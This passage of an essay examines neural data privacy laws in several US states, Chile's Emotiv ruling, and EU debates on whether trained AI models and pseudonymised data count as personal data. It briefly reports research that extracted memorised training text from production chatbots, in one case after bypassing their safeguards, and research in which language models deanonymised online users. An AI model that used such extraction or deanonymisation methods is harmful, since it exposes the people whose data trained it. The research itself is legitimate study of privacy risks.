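Researchers have reconstructed continuous language from fMRI, which requires no surgery, but Hanley and colleagues note that one such decoder needed 16 hours of recordings from the person whose language it was meant to decode. *A Roadmap for MEG Foundation Models* (2026) cites work in *Nature Neuroscience* on decoding typed sentences from outside the skull. Typing is deliberate and involves moving the fingers, so decoding it is quite different from decoding a private thought.

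EEG is the easiest signal to collect at home, but it reveals much less about language. Shahi and colleagues included a test of imagined speech, and none of their models scored above 0.08 after fine-tuning, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model in *LaBraM at Scale* averaged 59% across 23 tasks, including sleep stages, emotions and imagined movements.

Models are better at inferring some facts about a person than the contents of their thoughts. In *Open-fMIND*, a model pretrained on fMRI scored 94.5 at telling men's scans from women's, where guessing would score 50. But a network with random weights scored 87.7, so pretraining accounted for only part of the result. The pretrained model's predictions of cognitive ability correlated at about 0.41 with the real scores, so they accounted for roughly a sixth of the differences between people. On a set of scans from people with and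 without autism, it got the diagnosis right 62% of the time. Results like these can be useful in research on large groups, but they are much too weak for decisions about one person.

A model trained today might find epileptic activity in Ilse's EEG and make a poor guess at her mood. It could not work out what she was thinking about during those forty minutes. Poor guesses can still hurt her if an employer buys an attention monitor and believes its scores. And if the company keeps her EEG, it can run a better model on it in ten years.

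## What neural data laws say about later uses

When Colorado legislators passed the first American law on neural data, *House Bill 24-1058* (2024), they were thinking partly about how companies might later use old recordings. They declared in the bill that people who use neurotechnology (devices that record or alter nervous system activity) are unlikely to understand how far others can decode their data, "currently or in the future", and cannot choose which neural information to disclose.

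California followed later in 2024, Montana and Connecticut in 2025, and Vermont and Delaware in 2026. Kristen Mathews (2025), a lawyer, compared the first four laws in *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* and saw a decisive shift from broad privacy statutes to rules for particular technologies. But most of these laws still depend on the broad statutes to govern later uses.

Suppose Ilse had moved to one of these states and recorded her own EEG at home with a headset she bought to track her sleep. The headset's maker now wants to pretrain a brain foundation model on its customers' recordings.

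### Where the limit on later use comes from

Colorado's neural data law adds neural data to the "sensitive data" in the Colorado Privacy Act, a general law from 2021, but contains no rule on secondary use. The act, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 6-1-1308. Duties of controllers* (2025), requires a controller to have consent to process sensitive data. It also imposes a "duty to avoid secondary use". TrueVault's *Introduction to the Colorado Privacy Act* summarises this as requiring consent for any purpose that is not reasonably necessary to, or compatible with, the purposes the controller specified. That duty covers all personal data, so it applied to brain recordings linked to a customer's account even before the neural data law.

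The 2024 law applies to any processing after it took effect that August, including processing of recordings the headset maker had collected earlier. If Ilse had agreed only to sleep tracking, the company would have to ask her again before using her recordings to train a model that customers might adapt to estimate attention.

This assumes that her EEG counts as sensitive data. Colorado added the category of "biological data", which it defines as data used or intended for identification, and then stated that biological data include neural data. Victory (2025), writing for the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, argues in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* that the law therefore covers neural data only when a company uses them to identify someone, which companies rarely do. But the law's opening declaration lists biological data and neural data as two separate additions, and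 mentions identification only in the first. The sentence about neural data would also add little if those data had to meet the general definition, which already mentions neural properties. A court could adopt either reading, and until one does, a headset maker can reasonably argue that it needs no consent beyond what the secondary-use duty requires.

California's *Senate Bill No. 1223* (2024) adds neural data to a general law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. That act requires that a business use personal information only in ways "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which it was collected, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. State regulations tie this requirement to what consumers reasonably expect.

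California does not require consent for sensitive information, but people can tell a business to limit its use to what is necessary for the goods or services an average consumer would expect, according to a California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) memo on the bill. This right helps only people who use it. Victory also notes that the stricter treatment applies only when a business uses the information to infer characteristics about a consumer. A company that pretrains a model to fill in hidden stretches of EEG could argue that it is inferring nothing about Ilse. Even if she has exercised the right, the act lets the company keep using her data to improve its device.

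The other general acts have similar exceptions. The Colorado and Connecticut acts do not restrict internal research to improve or develop products, although Colorado allows only as much processing as that purpose needs. A headset maker could plausibly describe pretraining as internal research if it were developing a better sleep tracker, but less plausibly if it were developing a general-purpose model to sell to other companies.

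A company's size can also affect whether these laws apply, and many neurotechnology companies are small. Colorado's act generally applies to companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents a year, or 25,000 if they make money from selling data. Connecticut's act now applies to businesses that handle any sensitive data other than payment data.

| | Colorado | California | Montana | Connecticut |
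| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | August 2024 | January 2025 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Definition | Measurements of central or peripheral nervous system activity; perhaps only if used for identification | Measurements of central or peripheral activity, but not inferences from non-neural information | Measurements of central or peripheral activity and related data, but not physical effects such as breathing rate | Measurements of central nervous system activity |
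| Consent or opt-out | Consent | Right to limit use | Express consent | Consent |
| Secondary use | Consent, unless the new purpose is necessary or compatible | Must be necessary and proportionate to the original purpose or a compatible disclosed one | Separate consent for use beyond the primary purpose | Consent for a material new purpose, unless it is necessary or compatible |
| AI training | No specific rule | Risk assessment for some training, under state regulations | No specific rule | Privacy notice must disclose training of large language models |
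| Main exemptions | Health records, research, employment | Health records, clinical trials, non-profits, smaller businesses | Health records and clinical trials on conditions; companies without genetic data | Health records, research, employment, non-profits, universities |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and district attorneys | Privacy agency and attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

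### Montana's separate consents

Montana's *SB 163* (2025) adds "neurotechnology data" to the state's Genetic Information Privacy Act, which lawmakers had written for DNA tests. A company needs express consent to collect the data, and separate express consent to use them beyond the primary purpose of its product "and inherent contextual uses". It needs further consent to sell them or to share them with a third party, which it must name. If the third party wants them for research, the consent must also be informed. The company may not give the data to an employer or a health, life or long-term care insurer without express consent.

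This is the strictest secondary-use rule of the four. The act has no compatibility test, so a headset maker could not decide for itself that training a general-purpose model was close enough to sleep tracking. It might claim that improving its software was an inherent contextual use, a term the act does not define, but that argument would not cover a model meant for other companies' products.

The drafting may have undone much of this. The duties apply to an "entity", which the act still defines as an organisation that sells genetic tests to consumers or collects, uses or analyses genetic data. Victory suggests that lawmakers may have kept the old definition by accident. Under that definition, the act may miss the companies that worried legislators. A headset maker that handles no genetic data would not need the separate consents and would be subject only to Montana's general privacy act.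 The act may also have imposed new duties on hospitals, which health privacy law already covered. A hospital that runs genetic tests is an entity, and its EEGs are exempt only if it obtains separate informed consent for neural data and lets patients see their data, delete them and revoke consent.

According to a survey by the law firm Cooley (2026), an Illinois bill, SB 2994, as introduced, borrows Montana's requirement for separate consents but would apply it to any organisation that sells neurotechnology to consumers or handles neurotechnology data. People could also sue for at least $2,500 if the organisation was negligent and $15,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly.

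### Connecticut's five factors and its AI notice

Connecticut rewrote its general rule on later use in the same law that added neural data. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Senate Bill No. 1295* (2025), a controller needs consent for a "material new purpose" that is neither reasonably necessary to the disclosed purposes nor compatible with them. The controller must consider five factors. Four match the GDPR's: the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the effect on the person and the safeguards. The fifth is what the person reasonably expected at collection, given the disclosed purposes, and it replaces the GDPR's factor on the nature of the data.

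This means that only the person's expectations at the time of collection count. If the headset maker started training AI on recordings next year, it could not argue that customers had come to expect this from reading about AI. It could still influence their original expectations, because the law bases those on the company's own disclosures.

Connecticut also requires consent for processing neural data, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The processing must also be reasonably necessary for its purpose. If someone withdraws consent, the company must stop processing the data within 15 days.

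Since July 2026, privacy notices in Connecticut must also state whether the company collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models. None of the other three statutes mentions AI training. Connecticut's requirement is easy to meet because a company only has to say whether it does this, without describing the model or its uses. The requirement gives people no new right to refuse. The chatbot company would have to include the statement if it served people in Connecticut. The headset maker would not have to disclose its pretraining, because a brain foundation model is not a large language model.

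### The laws of 2026

Vermont passed two laws. The first, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), recognises rights including "mental and neural data privacy" and freedom of thought, but defines none of its terms and imposes no duties on companies. According to Cooley, the original bill would have made companies delete neural data after people withdrew consent, and let individuals sue. Under the final act, an advisory council is instead to recommend definitions and protections by 15 January 2027.

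Vermont's new general privacy act, described in Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*, provides the practical protection. From January 2028, companies there will need consent to process neural data, and consent for a material new purpose that is neither necessary to nor compatible with the purposes they disclosed. Like the older acts, it exempts internal use of data to improve products. Only the attorney general can enforce it, though the legislature has said it will consider letting people sue if the attorney general's office does not get enough money.

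Delaware's HB 380 takes effect in January 2027 and is stricter about passing data on. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* explains that a company may sell sensitive data, which will include neural data, only if the sale is strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer requested. The company must also give clear notice, obtain consent and keep a record of it for five years. The maker of Ilse's headset doesn't need to sell her EEG to an AI developer to track her sleep, so the rule comes close to banning such sales even if she consents.

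The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, objects in its *Comments on Delaware Privacy Letter HB380* that a company would have to work out every way of providing a service before it knew which data were strictly necessary. That could be hard for a complicated service, but it is easy for a sleep tracker. The sale rule does not stop the tracker's maker from training its own model on the recordings, but this requires consent, and the training must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to purposes the maker has disclosed.

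In Delaware, a company that passes the data to another company must also limit the recipient to specified purposes by contract and check its practices using questionnaires and documents. Most privacy acts leave more of this to the parties.

### Five hard cases

Information that seems similar can fall under one definition but not another. The table assumes that Ilse lives in each state in turn and that the company is large enough for the law to apply.

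| Information | Colorado | California | Montana | Connecticut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EEG from a home headset | Neural data, but perhaps not sensitive | Covered | Covered only if the maker handles genetic data | Covered |
| EEG in a hospital record | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt only with separate consent | Exempt |
| Muscle signals from a wristband | Probably neural data | Probably covered | Doubtful | Not covered |
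| Eye tracking by camera | Doubtful | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Mood inferred from chatbot messages | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The two EEGs could contain the same signal, but federal health privacy law governs the hospital's recording. Connecticut also exempts information derived from such records and de-identified under federal rules. A hospital there could still release de-identified recordings to developers, as Temple did.

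Wristbands like the one Meta began selling with its display glasses in 2025 detect electrical activity in the muscles when the wearer moves, or starts to move, a finger. Nerves outside the brain and spinal cord trigger this activity, so the signals probably count as neural data in Colorado and California, whose definitions include the peripheral nervous system. The maker could argue that it measures muscles rather than nerves. Montana's definition excludes "motor activity", and Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system. Victory doubts that anyone can fully separate central from peripheral nervous system data, since the two systems work together.

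Eye tracking can show what catches someone's attention, but the camera records the eye rather than the nerves that control it. Montana's law expressly excludes pupil dilation, and California's excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. Colorado's and Connecticut's laws have no such exclusion, so a regulator could try to treat eye-tracking data as neural data, though the word "measuring" suggests a more direct recording of nerve activity.

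None of the four definitions covers a mood inferred from text, though other categories of sensitive data may cover some of these inferences. Connecticut protects data revealing a mental or physical health condition, which would include Ilse's questions about seizures and probably an inference that she was depressed. An inference that she was lonely, bored or easy to persuade would get only the ordinary protection for personal data, although a company might find it more useful.

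These laws also offer little protection against attention monitors in offices. Connecticut and Colorado both exclude people acting as employees from their definitions of a consumer. California's act covers workers. A bill introduced there in 2026, AB 1883, would also bar employers from using surveillance tools that collect neural data, according to Cooley.

### Whether the law should cover inferences

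The case for a wider category is that people are harmed by what others learn about their minds, whichever sensor collected the data. In *Beyond neural data* (2024), Patrick Magee, Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany propose protecting "cognitive biometric data", which would include eye movements, heart rate and other measurements from which someone can infer a mental state. Victory similarly argues that when companies combine heart rate, breathing, perspiration and speech to infer emotions, the result is functionally no different from data taken directly from the nervous system, and may reveal more.

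Chatbots make this argument stronger. A neural data law protects Ilse's EEG more than her chatbot messages, even though a model today could make only a poor guess at her mood from the EEG and she may have told the chatbot outright that she was frightened.

The main objection is that almost everything people do reveals something about their minds. Typing and moving a mouse involve the nervous system, as Victory points out, and a bookshop that recommends a novel has inferred what its customer enjoys. Requiring consent for every such inference would cause consent fatigue. According to the compliance company Captain Compliance, industry groups raised a similar objection to Delaware's law, warning that its language on inferences could cover routine analytics.

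Some supporters of neural data laws want to keep them narrow. The Neurorights Foundation, a non-profit that worked on three of the first four laws, advises states in *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* not to cover inferences from non-neural sensors. It calls those data much less sensitive and warns that each type has its own corporate defenders. In June 2025 the American Medical Association also opposed widening the definition, arguing that data from non-neural sensors are a distinct category with different regulatory needs.

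The political argument is persuasive, since California's bill passed 38 to 0 in one chamber and 76 to 0 in the other. The claim about sensitivity is much weaker, because although a heart-rate trace may be less sensitive than an EEG, a year of private conversations is not. The foundation also wrote that all four states had considered and rejected the broader approach, and Delaware has since moved closer to it.

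Delaware will treat an inference as sensitive if someone uses it to "reveal or identify" a sensitive category, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026). This largely answers the objection that the law would cover everything, because the rule depends on what a company does. A pharmacy may hold a list of purchases without inferring anything from it, but if it used the list to identify customers with depression, the law would cover that inference. The law doesn't cover ordinary moods unless they reveal something on Delaware's list of sensitive categories, such as a health condition.

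The same feature makes the rule less useful against training. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on Ilse's messages might not infer anything about her mental health at that stage. A customer who later uses the model to sort job applicants by mood is making inferences about the applicants rather than Ilse. Delaware's rule could apply to that customer if the inferences revealed a health condition, but it would give Ilse no control over how her messages contributed to the model.

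### Whether neural data need a law of their own

Some critics object to singling out the nervous system at all. Victory warns that these laws encourage "neuroessentialism", the belief that neural data are fundamentally different from other revealing data, and exaggerate what the devices can do. Neural measurements give only clues about what someone may be thinking or feeling, as does a browsing history. Critics can also point out that general privacy acts already restricted secondary use of brain recordings.

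Colorado's legislators distinguished neural data from browsing data by how much control people have over what they disclose. Ilse can decide not to type a question about seizures, but she cannot decide which signals her headset picks up, and neither she nor the maker knows what a future model will detect in them. Her first decision therefore rested on very little information, which is a good reason to require fresh consent for later uses. Her lack of control does not show that the nervous system is unique, because people have little control over their pupils either.

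The laws also respond to how companies handle neural data. A 2024 Neurorights Foundation review of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies' policies found that 29 appeared to have access to users' neural data without meaningful limits. A general privacy act could in principle address this, but naming neural data as a category leaves a headset maker less room to claim that its recordings are ordinary product data. Only 23 states have a general privacy act. In the others, a neural data law would have to include its own limit on secondary use.

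Sean Pauzauskie, the foundation's medical director and a supporter of the laws, said in Truthout's *States Pass Neural Privacy Laws to Protect Brain Data Collected by Devices* that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana were meant to protect neural data rather than to regulate any algorithm that might use them. Critics are right that the laws' boundary is scientifically arbitrary, but that is a stronger reason to extend the same protection to similar data than to withdraw it from EEGs.

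### Wider proposals

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, took a broader approach in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, adopted in November 2025. It covers neural data and other data that can be used to infer mental states. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use on children and warns against monitoring workers' productivity. The recommendation does not legally bind member states, which makes a wide definition easier to adopt than in a statute that imposes fines.

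Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act (MIND Act) in September 2025. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, to study how companies use both neural data and related information, such as eye movements and heart rate, and to recommend rules. It would not itself restrict what a company may do with a recording. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

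Two state bills addressed later use more directly:

- **California's SB 44.** Introduced for the 2025–26 session, it would have required a business that collected neural data through a brain-computer interface to use them only for the purpose of collection, and to delete them once it had achieved that purpose. It does not appear to have become law before the session ended.
- **Alabama's HB 263.** As Cooley describes the bill's introduced version, it would bar uses beyond what an average customer would reasonably expect a product to need. But it would then let a company go beyond this if it first notified customers and gave them a chance to object. Alabama was not among the five states with neural data laws that Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted in mid-2026.

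SB 44 would have been stricter than the GDPR, which allows compatible uses. Under a rule like SB 44's, the headset maker could not train AI on recordings it had collected only to track sleep, but it could have named "sleep tracking and AI development" as its purposes from the start.

### Enforcement and the Chilean ruling

No American state appears to have publicly brought a case under its neural data provisions. Connecticut's have been in force for only five months, and Vermont's and Delaware's have not yet taken effect. Colorado's have applied for more than two years, but their central definition remains untested. In these states, individuals generally cannot sue under the privacy acts over the misuse of neural data, so disputes reach a court only if a public authority brings a case.

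Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul has a similar law, according to heise online's *Consumer protection*. The most important ruling on later use comes from Chile, in a case brought by Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the Chilean amendment. He had bought a headset from Emotiv, the company that later pretrained a model partly on the Temple recordings. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, and he could not export them without a paid licence. He argued, among other things, that the company might reuse or sell his data. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it used anonymised data for research.

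In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi. It held that scientific research required specific consent that stated the research's purpose, and that a company could not infer that consent from what a customer accepted when buying a device. It ordered Emotiv to delete his information and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset.

The court relied on Chile's law on research with human subjects as well as on the constitution, so judges elsewhere could not simply copy the ruling. But its reasoning deals with secondary use more directly than most American statutes do. If a headset maker in Connecticut removed identifying details from its recordings and met the conditions for de-identified data, the state's privacy act would no longer cover them. In Girardi's case, Emotiv still needed consent even though it claimed to have anonymised the data. The court ordered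 Emotiv to delete the data held in its cloud or portals, but the order did not mention trained models.

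## When a trained model still counts as personal data

The GDPR does not cover anonymous information. If the chatbot company trains a model on Ilse's messages and the finished model is anonymous, purpose limitation does not restrict what the company or its customers do with the weights. According to the EDPB, that holds even if the training was unlawful, although some scholars want purpose limitation to apply to models as well. If the weights still contain personal data about Ilse, everyone who stores, copies or sells them needs a purpose and a lawful basis.

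### The test in Opinion 28/2024

In response to a question from the Irish authority, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data can itself fall within the definition of personal data. Training data can remain "absorbed" in the weights, and their mathematical form makes no difference if someone can extract them.

A model is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

1. that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
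2. that someone obtains such data by querying it, whether or not they meant to.

The EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries are both "insignificant" for every person in the training set. A model that has memorised one patient's record therefore fails, even if it retains no one else's. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, judged by objective factors such as cost, time, the other information available, and current and expected technology.

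Some models cannot count as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. For most others, the authority must look at evidence of where the data came from, what the developer filtered out, how it trained the model and how the model performed in tests. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than one anybody can download. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks tested. If the developer cannot support its claim of anonymity, the authority can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

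### Do the weights store anything about a person?

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the German city-state of Hamburg's data protection authority had reached a much simpler answer. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data at all. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. A language model breaks text into fragments called tokens. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller".
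2. The model stores mathematical relationships between tokens, such as how often "ller" follows "Mü".
3. Neither a token nor one of these relationships is information about a particular Mia Müller.
4. Storing the model is therefore not processing of personal data.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection contrasts tokens with vehicle identification numbers, which exist to identify a particular car and so its owner. It also rejects the comparison with encryption, because no key can restore a training set in full as one restores an encrypted text. On this view, training and outputs must still comply with the GDPR, but people's rights of access and erasure would not apply to the model itself. Denmark's data protection authority took a similar view in 2023, likening a model to a statistical report.

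The fourth point doesn't follow from the third. A hard disk that holds Ilse's medical file contains only ones and zeros, none of which is about her on its own. The test is whether someone can recover information about her from the whole arrangement.

The authority has a better argument about recovery. It argues that a model can produce a true statement by coincidence, and that an attacker needs expertise, time and access to the training data to tell memorized text from invented text. It considers this effort disproportionate, and possibly illegal. But in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), which the EDPB cites, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had already recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries. They checked the passages against a large collection of web text, so they didn't need OpenAI's training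 set. An employer who gets a plausible statement about Ilse's seizures may also act on it without checking it.

At the other end of the debate, *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that these models are personal data, and that this has legal consequences from data collection to the publication of weights. It relies on evidence that most language models memorise parts of their training text word for word or almost word for word, and it counts knowledge of facts about people as a weaker form of memorisation. It also notes that researchers have altered specific facts inside models, which is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg view that nobody can adjust the weights so specifically.

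The presumption that a trained model is personal data is convincing for a large language model that can reproduce the biographies of thousands of people, but it would be a poor one for a small model that sorts EEGs into sleep stages, which may contain no recoverable information about anyone.

*Language models with and without personal data*, by the law firm VISCHER, offers a fourth reading. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, and would decide for each application whether anyone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that identifies a person. The same weights could then be personal data in a public chatbot but not in a program that only sorts invoices. This makes sense for a company that keeps tight control of the program, but less sense for published weights, because anyone who downloads them can enter any prompt.

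The EDPB's case-by-case approach is slower than any of these but the easiest to defend, because models differ widely in how much they remember.

### How much models remember

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured how reliably models continued short excerpts from books word for word. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce excerpts of 50 tokens at least half the time. The figure was 4.4% for a Meta model of similar size from 2023.

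Safeguards on commercial products reduce such leaks but don't remove what the model has memorised. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 76.8% of the same novel nearly verbatim from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. They had to bypass safeguards in the other two models they tested, and then recovered 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which refused to continue.

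These results show that weights can hold long stretches of text. They are weaker evidence that weights hold Ilse's messages, because she sent each message once, while a famous novel appears on the web in many copies and quotations.

Studies of ordinary training text are more reassuring. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that each parameter could store about 3.6 bits. The largest could therefore store about 675 megabytes, far less than the text used to train a modern language model. Once the training data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less of each example and relied more on general patterns. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested methods for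 identifying which texts a model had trained on. In realistic conditions, even strong methods scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

But the EDPB's test protects each individual, so a low average risk is not enough. Morris and colleagues found that models were more likely to memorise text with rare words. A model is therefore probably more likely to memorise someone's account of blacking out twice at a bookkeeping job in Ghent than a question about spreadsheet formulas, which resembles thousands of others.

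Medical models give more cause for concern. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) examined language models trained further on medical text, including more than 13,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven health system. The models memorised considerably more than studies of general-purpose text had reported. Up to 87% of what they memorised in further pretraining remained after fine-tuning on new medical tasks, so a developer can't count on later training to remove it.

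Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on coded hospital records in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. Their tests were designed to distinguish memorization of individual patients from general medical patterns. If a model predicts epilepsy from a patient's age and prescriptions, for example, it may be relying on which people usually take those drugs. They found that the model revealed more about a patient when the tester already knew more. That limits the danger in practice, because someone who needs a dozen of a patient's laboratory results to learn one more fact probably already has the patient's file. Patients with unusual conditions face a greater risk because fewer people share their pattern.

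On this evidence, a developer that fine-tunes a model on private conversations or hospital notes should not assume that the model is anonymous. The developer may be able to show that it is, but only by testing that model, paying particular attention to the most unusual people in the data.

### The Single Resolution Board case

The hospital in Ghent might replace Ilse's name with a code before sending her EEG to the company building the brain foundation model. Whether the EEG is still personal data for the company depends on *EDPS v SRB*, a ruling of 4 September 2025.

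In 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, placed Spain's Banco Popular under a resolution scheme and sold it to Banco Santander. The bank's former shareholders and creditors were entitled to compensation only if they would have fared better in an ordinary insolvency. The agency invited them to comment on this, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Only the agency could link the codes to the people who had commented, some of whom complained that it had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed with them, and the agency challenged its decision in court.

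The Court of Justice held that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. It also held that pseudonymised data may be anonymous for a recipient that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the people concerned. But the agency could identify the commenters when it collected their comments, so it should have told them who would receive the comments.

Under the ruling, the hospital must tell Ilse about the company even if the company could never identify her. But the company could argue that it received anonymous data, and that no rule on compatible use therefore applies to its training. If that argument succeeded, a developer would be free of purpose limitation before training began.

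The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain that if a company is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify the people in it, the data are personal for that transfer, and indirectly for the company too. A developer that plans to share recordings with headset makers would have to consider whether those makers could identify people in the recordings from what they know about their customers.

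### Isolating, linking and inferring

The guidelines, which the EDPB adopted in July 2026 and opened for consultation until 30 October, replace advice from 2014. They set three criteria:

| Criterion | What must be true | Example of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Record Isolation | No unique combination of details belongs to one person | A file contains one 44-year-old bookkeeper from Ghent with suspected epilepsy |
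| No Linkage | Nobody can match records to other information about the same people | A shop's purchase records match lists that customers have posted on a public website |
| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data | Salary totals for six engineers, and for five of them, reveal what the sixth earns |

The shop in the table comes from an EDPB example. It sells board games, and its customers log their collections online, as described in PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data*. An approximate match can also count as linkage, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

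Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous, while data that fail one need further analysis, because a unique record does not always identify a person. A controller can judge whether the data are anonymous separately for each likely recipient, or use a simpler and more cautious test that ignores differences in what recipients can do.

The "No Inference" criterion matters most for AI models, which contain few records to isolate or link. The EDPB counts an inference only if it depends on the person's own data. If a bank learns from old loans that people in certain circumstances rarely repay, and then rejects a new applicant, the data can still be anonymous because the applicant was never in it. The guidelines suggest producing the data once with a person's record and once without it, and checking whether the inference about that person still works. If it works equally well both times, it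 comes from the population and not from the individual.

This definition of a leak is sensible, but it leaves out much of what people fear from reuse. A disease model could still be anonymous even if an insurer used it to raise Ilse's premium, relying on patterns learned from her data and that of several hundred thousand other donors.

In its guidelines, the EDPB does not treat a contract that forbids re-identification as equivalent to a legal ban, and it gives even a legal ban less weight if there is evidence that people ignore it. After participants' records appeared for sale in April 2026, UK Biobank could hardly rely on its contracts alone to show that nobody would misuse a dataset.

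### The attempt to redefine personal data

In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding the relative approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if a later recipient had such means.

Supporters saw this as codifying the case law. Truth on the Market backed the new definition and a proposed power for the Commission to specify when pseudonymisation takes data outside the GDPR. It warned against letting the body that enforces a law be the only one to decide its scope. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reported.

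Wiewiórowski was right about the sentence on later recipients. Under the Court's reasoning, data can be personal for a company that passes them to someone able to identify people, and the proposal would have changed that. A developer that could not extract anything from its own model might then have published the weights without considering what better-equipped people could extract.

The Commission also drafted a recital, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), under which a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it. Its example was the ban on re-identifying people in the European Health Data Space. The EDPB's guidelines make the same assumption unless there is evidence of a real risk that people will break the law.

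The member states removed the new definition in their first rewrite in February, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). A Council of the EU paper instead proposed a new Article 29a, which would move the test of reasonably likely means from the recitals into the articles and ask the EDPB for an opinion on anonymisation. A compromise of 3 September then restored part of the Commission's idea by stating that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual, according to Tar's *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (2026).

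The position governments agreed in October keeps the general definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* describes the definition as unchanged only on the surface, since the new rules are meant to make AI training easier. How much easier they make it will depend largely on the technical criteria for deciding that an organisation cannot identify anyone.

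### Anonymous at release, personal later

The criteria for when a trained model counts as personal data will have to account for AI that is good at identifying people. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of real Reddit users and asked them to infer traits such as location, income and sex, most of which the users had not stated outright. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators.

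By 2026 researchers had moved from guessing people's traits to identifying them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could match pseudonymous accounts to the same people's profiles elsewhere. In the best result, the AI found 68% of the true matches, and nine in ten of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy. An AI agent with internet access also identified some Hacker News users from their pseudonymous posts, which would have taken a dedicated investigator hours. The rate for the general public is probably lower, because the experiments covered people who write a lot online and could only score accounts whose owners the researchers could confirm, though models have improved since.

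Such results change the legal answer because the test depends on how much effort it takes to identify someone. Suppose the hospital had released neurologists' notes on 10,000 patients in 2020, without names. Someone could have spent an afternoon connecting one note to a bookkeeper who had written about her blackouts on a forum. Doing that for every patient would have taken years, so the hospital might reasonably have called the risk insignificant. If an AI agent can now search for all 10,000 patients in a weekend, the risk is no longer insignificant, even though the notes are the same.

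The EDPB accepts that anonymous data become personal again once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, and that the controller is then accountable for any processing of them. The board expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of re-identification, and recommends safety margins and regular reassessment.

The same can happen to a model. Its weights stay fixed after release, but methods of recovering data from them improve, and people who query it may learn more from other sources. What follows depends on who holds the weights:

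- **The developer runs the model on its own servers.** It can test the model again, block new kinds of leak, or withdraw it. If the model has become personal data, the developer needs a purpose and a lawful basis to keep using it.
- **The developer has published the weights.** Thousands of people may have copies. Each could become a controller without knowing it, and neither the developer nor an authority can recall the files.

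It is unclear how purpose limitation would apply to someone who downloaded a model that was anonymous at the time but later came to count as personal data. The downloader never collected anything from the people whose data trained the model. An authority would presumably look at why the original collector, such as a hospital or chatbot company, gathered the data, but the downloader may have no way of finding that out.

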